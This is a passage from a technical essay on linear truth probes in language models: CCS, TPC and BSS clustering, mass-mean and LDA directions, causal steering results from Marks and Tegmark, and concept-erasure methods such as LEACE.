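TPC ranks every rival above truth. K-means ranks truth above only the narrower bell curve, while BSS ranks truth above every rival except the one with equally tight groups further apart. BSS can therefore still pick out an inserted word or opinion instead of truth, since such features also divide the questions into two groups.

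In the appendix of Burns and colleagues' paper, BSS beats TPC on T0 by 79.0 to 65.3 percent, which shows that true and false answers can form two tight groups even when another direction has more variance. With a misleading prefix, BSS falls to 74.6 percent but remains ten points ahead of TPC. T0 was trained on most of the test datasets, which may have made its groups unusually tight. On RoBERTa and T5, TPC does slightly better than BSS, so looking for groups isn't always better than looking for variance.

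BSS also needs a lot of data. If there are more dimensions than difference vectors, any division of the questions into groups usually has a direction with zero loss, because all the questions in a group have the same projection onto it. The loss then can't be used to tell which division matters, and the result depends on where the search stops. This would be a serious problem with the 600 pairs from a single prompt.

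### Measuring prominence with labels

With labels, no search is necessary. The mass-mean direction is

$$\delta = \mu_T - \mu_F,$$

the mean activation of true examples minus that of false ones. For difference vectors, the two classes are the questions whose first answer is right and those whose first answer is wrong.

Marks and Tegmark prefer the mass-mean direction to the one from logistic regression, the usual linear classifier, because logistic regression also adjusts for interference from other features. Suppose truth moves an activation by $\pm(1, 0)$ and an unrelated feature moves it by $\pm(2, 2)$, with noise of variance 0.1 in each coordinate. The mass-mean direction is $(1, 0)$, the direction in which truth moves the activation. But the unrelated feature also affects the first coordinate, so classifying by the sign of that coordinate gives about 50 percent accuracy. The direction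 $(1, -1)$ cancels the unrelated feature and classifies about 99 percent of examples correctly, but it is 45 degrees from the direction in which truth moves the activation.

A correction gives the mass-mean probe the same advantage. It multiplies $\delta$ by the inverse of $\Sigma_W$, the covariance matrix within the two classes, to give

$$p(x) = \sigma\big(\delta^{\top}\Sigma_W^{-1}x\big)$$

for centred activations. This is linear discriminant analysis. Marks and Tegmark prove that its direction is the same as that of logistic regression if both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance and there is unlimited data. They use the correction only when the test statements come from the same dataset as the training statements, since interfering features may differ elsewhere.

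The uncorrected mass-mean direction is more useful for measuring prominence. If a fraction $p$ of the examples belongs to one class, the total covariance splits into two parts:

$$\Sigma = \Sigma_W + p(1-p)\,\delta\delta^{\top}, \qquad \text{between-class share} = \frac{p(1-p)\,\lVert\delta\rVert^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j}.$$

Unlike the ordinary variance share, the between-class share leaves out the spread within each class. In the two-coordinate example, the between-class share is 11 percent. The mass-mean direction has 55 percent of the total variance, mostly because the unrelated feature also varies along it, and the best classifier's direction has only 7 percent, so neither variance share is a reliable substitute for the between-class share. The variance shares that Poulis and colleagues report are for classifier directions, so they could be higher or lower than the between-class shares of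 the same data.

The cosines between $\delta$ and the components show where truth ranks. Their squares sum to one over all components, so a cosine near 1 means truth lies almost entirely on one component. If several cosines are moderate, truth is spread across those components. The table applies both measures to earlier versions of the worked example.

| Setting | Between-class share | Cosine with first component | Cosine with second component |
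|---|---|---|---|
| $b = 2$ | 8.0% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| $b = 4$ | 7.2% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| $b = 3$, typical sample | 7.6% | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| $b = 4$, rival matches the right answer on 75% of questions | 10.4% | 0.90 | 0.44 |

Labels can't be used to separate truth from a feature correlated with it in the data. In the last row, truth and the rival are correlated, so the class means differ along both. This inflates the between-class share and makes the first component look closely aligned with truth, although TPC's predictions there still follow the rival.

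Small samples also inflate the between-class share, because the means of two random groups differ by chance. This adds about $1/N$ to the share, or 0.17 percentage points for 600 pairs. Shuffling the labels and repeating the calculation would show the size of this effect in real activations.

The right answer explains a proportion $p(1-p)(v_k\cdot\delta)^2/\lambda_k$ of the variance along component $k$. Components are uncorrelated, so these proportions add when a classifier combines several components. On SNLI, Schouten and Bloem found that the first and third components each classified 77 percent of questions correctly at the answer word. If the groups are normally distributed and equal in size, that accuracy corresponds to a proportion of 35 percent for each component. Together, the two components would give a proportion of 71 percent, enough for 94 percent accuracy. The best of 30 CCS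 runs reached 90 percent, which supports the earlier suggestion that the direction of truth is at an angle to both components.

### Accuracy and causal effect

Marks and Tegmark compared mass-mean, logistic regression and CCS probes on statements unlike their training data. The three had similar average accuracy in LLaMA-2-13B and 70B, but the mass-mean probe did worse than the others in the 7B model.

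The probes differed much more when Marks and Tegmark used the directions to change the model's answers. The prompt contained two statements about Spanish translations, labelled "TRUE" or "FALSE", followed by a third for the model to label. They added the probe's direction to the activations at the end of the third statement if it was false, and subtracted the direction if it was true. They measured the model's probability of "TRUE" minus its probability of "FALSE".

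Let $D_T$ and $D_F$ be the average of this difference for true and false statements without intervention, and $D_F^*$ the average for false statements after it. The effect is

$$\frac{D_F^* - D_F}{D_T - D_F}.$$

The effect is 0 if the intervention changes nothing and 1 if the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it does true ones. The effect in the other direction has the same form.

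| Training statements | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Mass-mean | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and negations | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
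| "Larger than" | Logistic regression | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| "Larger than" | Mass-mean | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Mass-mean | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | CCS | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 1.02 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
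| Likely and unlikely text | Mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The mass-mean direction had the largest effect in 14 of 16 comparisons, excluding the probes trained on likely and unlikely text. The differences in effect were often large in the 13B model, even though the probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well. A direction that is good for reading truth from the activations can therefore be poor for changing how the model treats a statement.

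The weaker effect of logistic regression and CCS could reflect smaller changes to the activations as well as less suitable directions. Marks and Tegmark scaled each probe's vector so that adding it to the average false statement's activation moved its score on that probe to the average true statement's score. For the mass-mean probe, the scaled vector is $\delta$ itself. For any other linear probe, it is the projection of $\delta$ onto the probe's direction, which has the length of $\delta$ multiplied by the cosine of the angle between them.

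These interventions provide information that variance can't, because they test whether later layers respond to a change along the direction. They also avoid the rescaling objection. If a matrix $S$ stretches the activations and the next layer compensates, $\delta$ becomes $S\delta$, and adding it has the same effect as before:

$$(WS^{-1})(Sh + S\delta) = W(h + \delta).$$

The effect of moving an activation from the false mean to the true mean has not changed, even though truth may now account for a different share of the variance.

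But a causal effect doesn't establish that a direction represents truth in general. Mass-mean directions from likely and unlikely nonfactual text had effects of up to 0.70, although the corresponding probes classified some kinds of statement worse than chance. Truth and text probability have a 0.95 correlation among the Spanish translations, so a direction for probable text may be enough to change the labels. Accuracy can also rise while the causal effect falls. Adding "smaller than" statements to the training data made probes more accurate on the Spanish statements, but in the 13B model it lowered the mass-mean effect from 0.71 to 0.26.

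### Twenty directions and one difference of means

Two findings about CCS seem to contradict each other. Both come from experiments on UnifiedQA and GPT-J, limited to datasets where a supervised probe reached at least 90 percent accuracy. Recursive CCS, proposed by Nora Belrose, runs CCS repeatedly and requires each new direction to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Its average accuracy fell only slightly over 20 rounds. In UnifiedQA, for example, removing the first direction lowered accuracy from 92 to 91 percent. But removing the mass-mean direction alone reduced the accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes to about 50 percent.

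The worked example shows that truth can lie along a single direction, $t$, while many mutually perpendicular directions each classify the questions well. We can choose 20 such directions, all perpendicular to the rival, that each have a cosine of $1/\sqrt{20} \approx 0.22$ with $t$. Along each of them, the groups lie at $\pm 0.67$ with a standard deviation of 0.32, so each direction classifies about 98 percent of the questions correctly.

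Removing one of these directions leaves 97 percent of the length of $\delta$, so the other 19 still separate the groups. Removing $t$ removes all of $\delta$, and with it the difference between the groups along all 20 directions. Twenty accurate directions therefore don't imply that the model has 20 separate representations of truth, or that truth occupies 20 principal components.

Researchers who remove gender and similar attributes from word vectors had already seen this pattern. *Null It Out* (2020) explains that removing one classifier's direction often isn't enough, because several directions can partly capture the same attribute. Its method trains a classifier, removes its direction, and repeats. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) found that removing the difference between the class means just once achieved what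 took this method 10 to 15 rounds. A nonlinear classifier could still identify gender with 81.6 percent accuracy after that single removal.

Removing the mean difference works largely because of linear algebra, as commenters on the CCS experiment pointed out. The means of two classes differ by a single vector, however many coordinates predict the label. One commenter generated random data, without a language model, in which two separate coordinates each predicted the label. Removing the mean difference from that data left no good linear classifier.

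*LEACE* (2023), which introduced the erasure method of that name, proves more generally that if the class means are equal, no linear predictor can have a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction. This holds for any loss that is convex in the prediction, including the one that logistic regression minimises. By convexity, a linear predictor's average loss can't be lower than it would be if every example were at its class mean. If the means are equal, every example would then get the same prediction, so the predictor can't do better than the best constant.

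The theorem concerns loss, and accuracy can behave differently. Suppose ten false examples lie at 0, nine true ones at 1, and one true one at −9. Both means are 0, but a threshold at 0.5 classifies 95 percent of the examples correctly. Haghighatkhah and colleagues identify such outliers as a weakness of removing the mean difference, and propose a method based on medians that is more robust but takes a lot of computation in many dimensions. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that AUROC can also remain informative when the means are equal, and in this example it is 0.9. The fall in accuracy to 50 percent in UnifiedQA and GPT-J suggests that such outliers weren't important in those activations, but it doesn't show that the models represent truth along a single direction.

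Truth can remain linearly readable within part of a dataset after the overall mean difference is removed. In the two-direction model of Bürger and colleagues, the polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ cancels in a balanced mixture of affirmative and negated statements, so the mass-mean direction is the general truth direction $t_G$. After $t_G$ is removed, true and false affirmative statements still differ by $2t_P$, and negated ones by $-2t_P$. A linear classifier would then fail on the mixture but could still succeed on either kind of statement alone.
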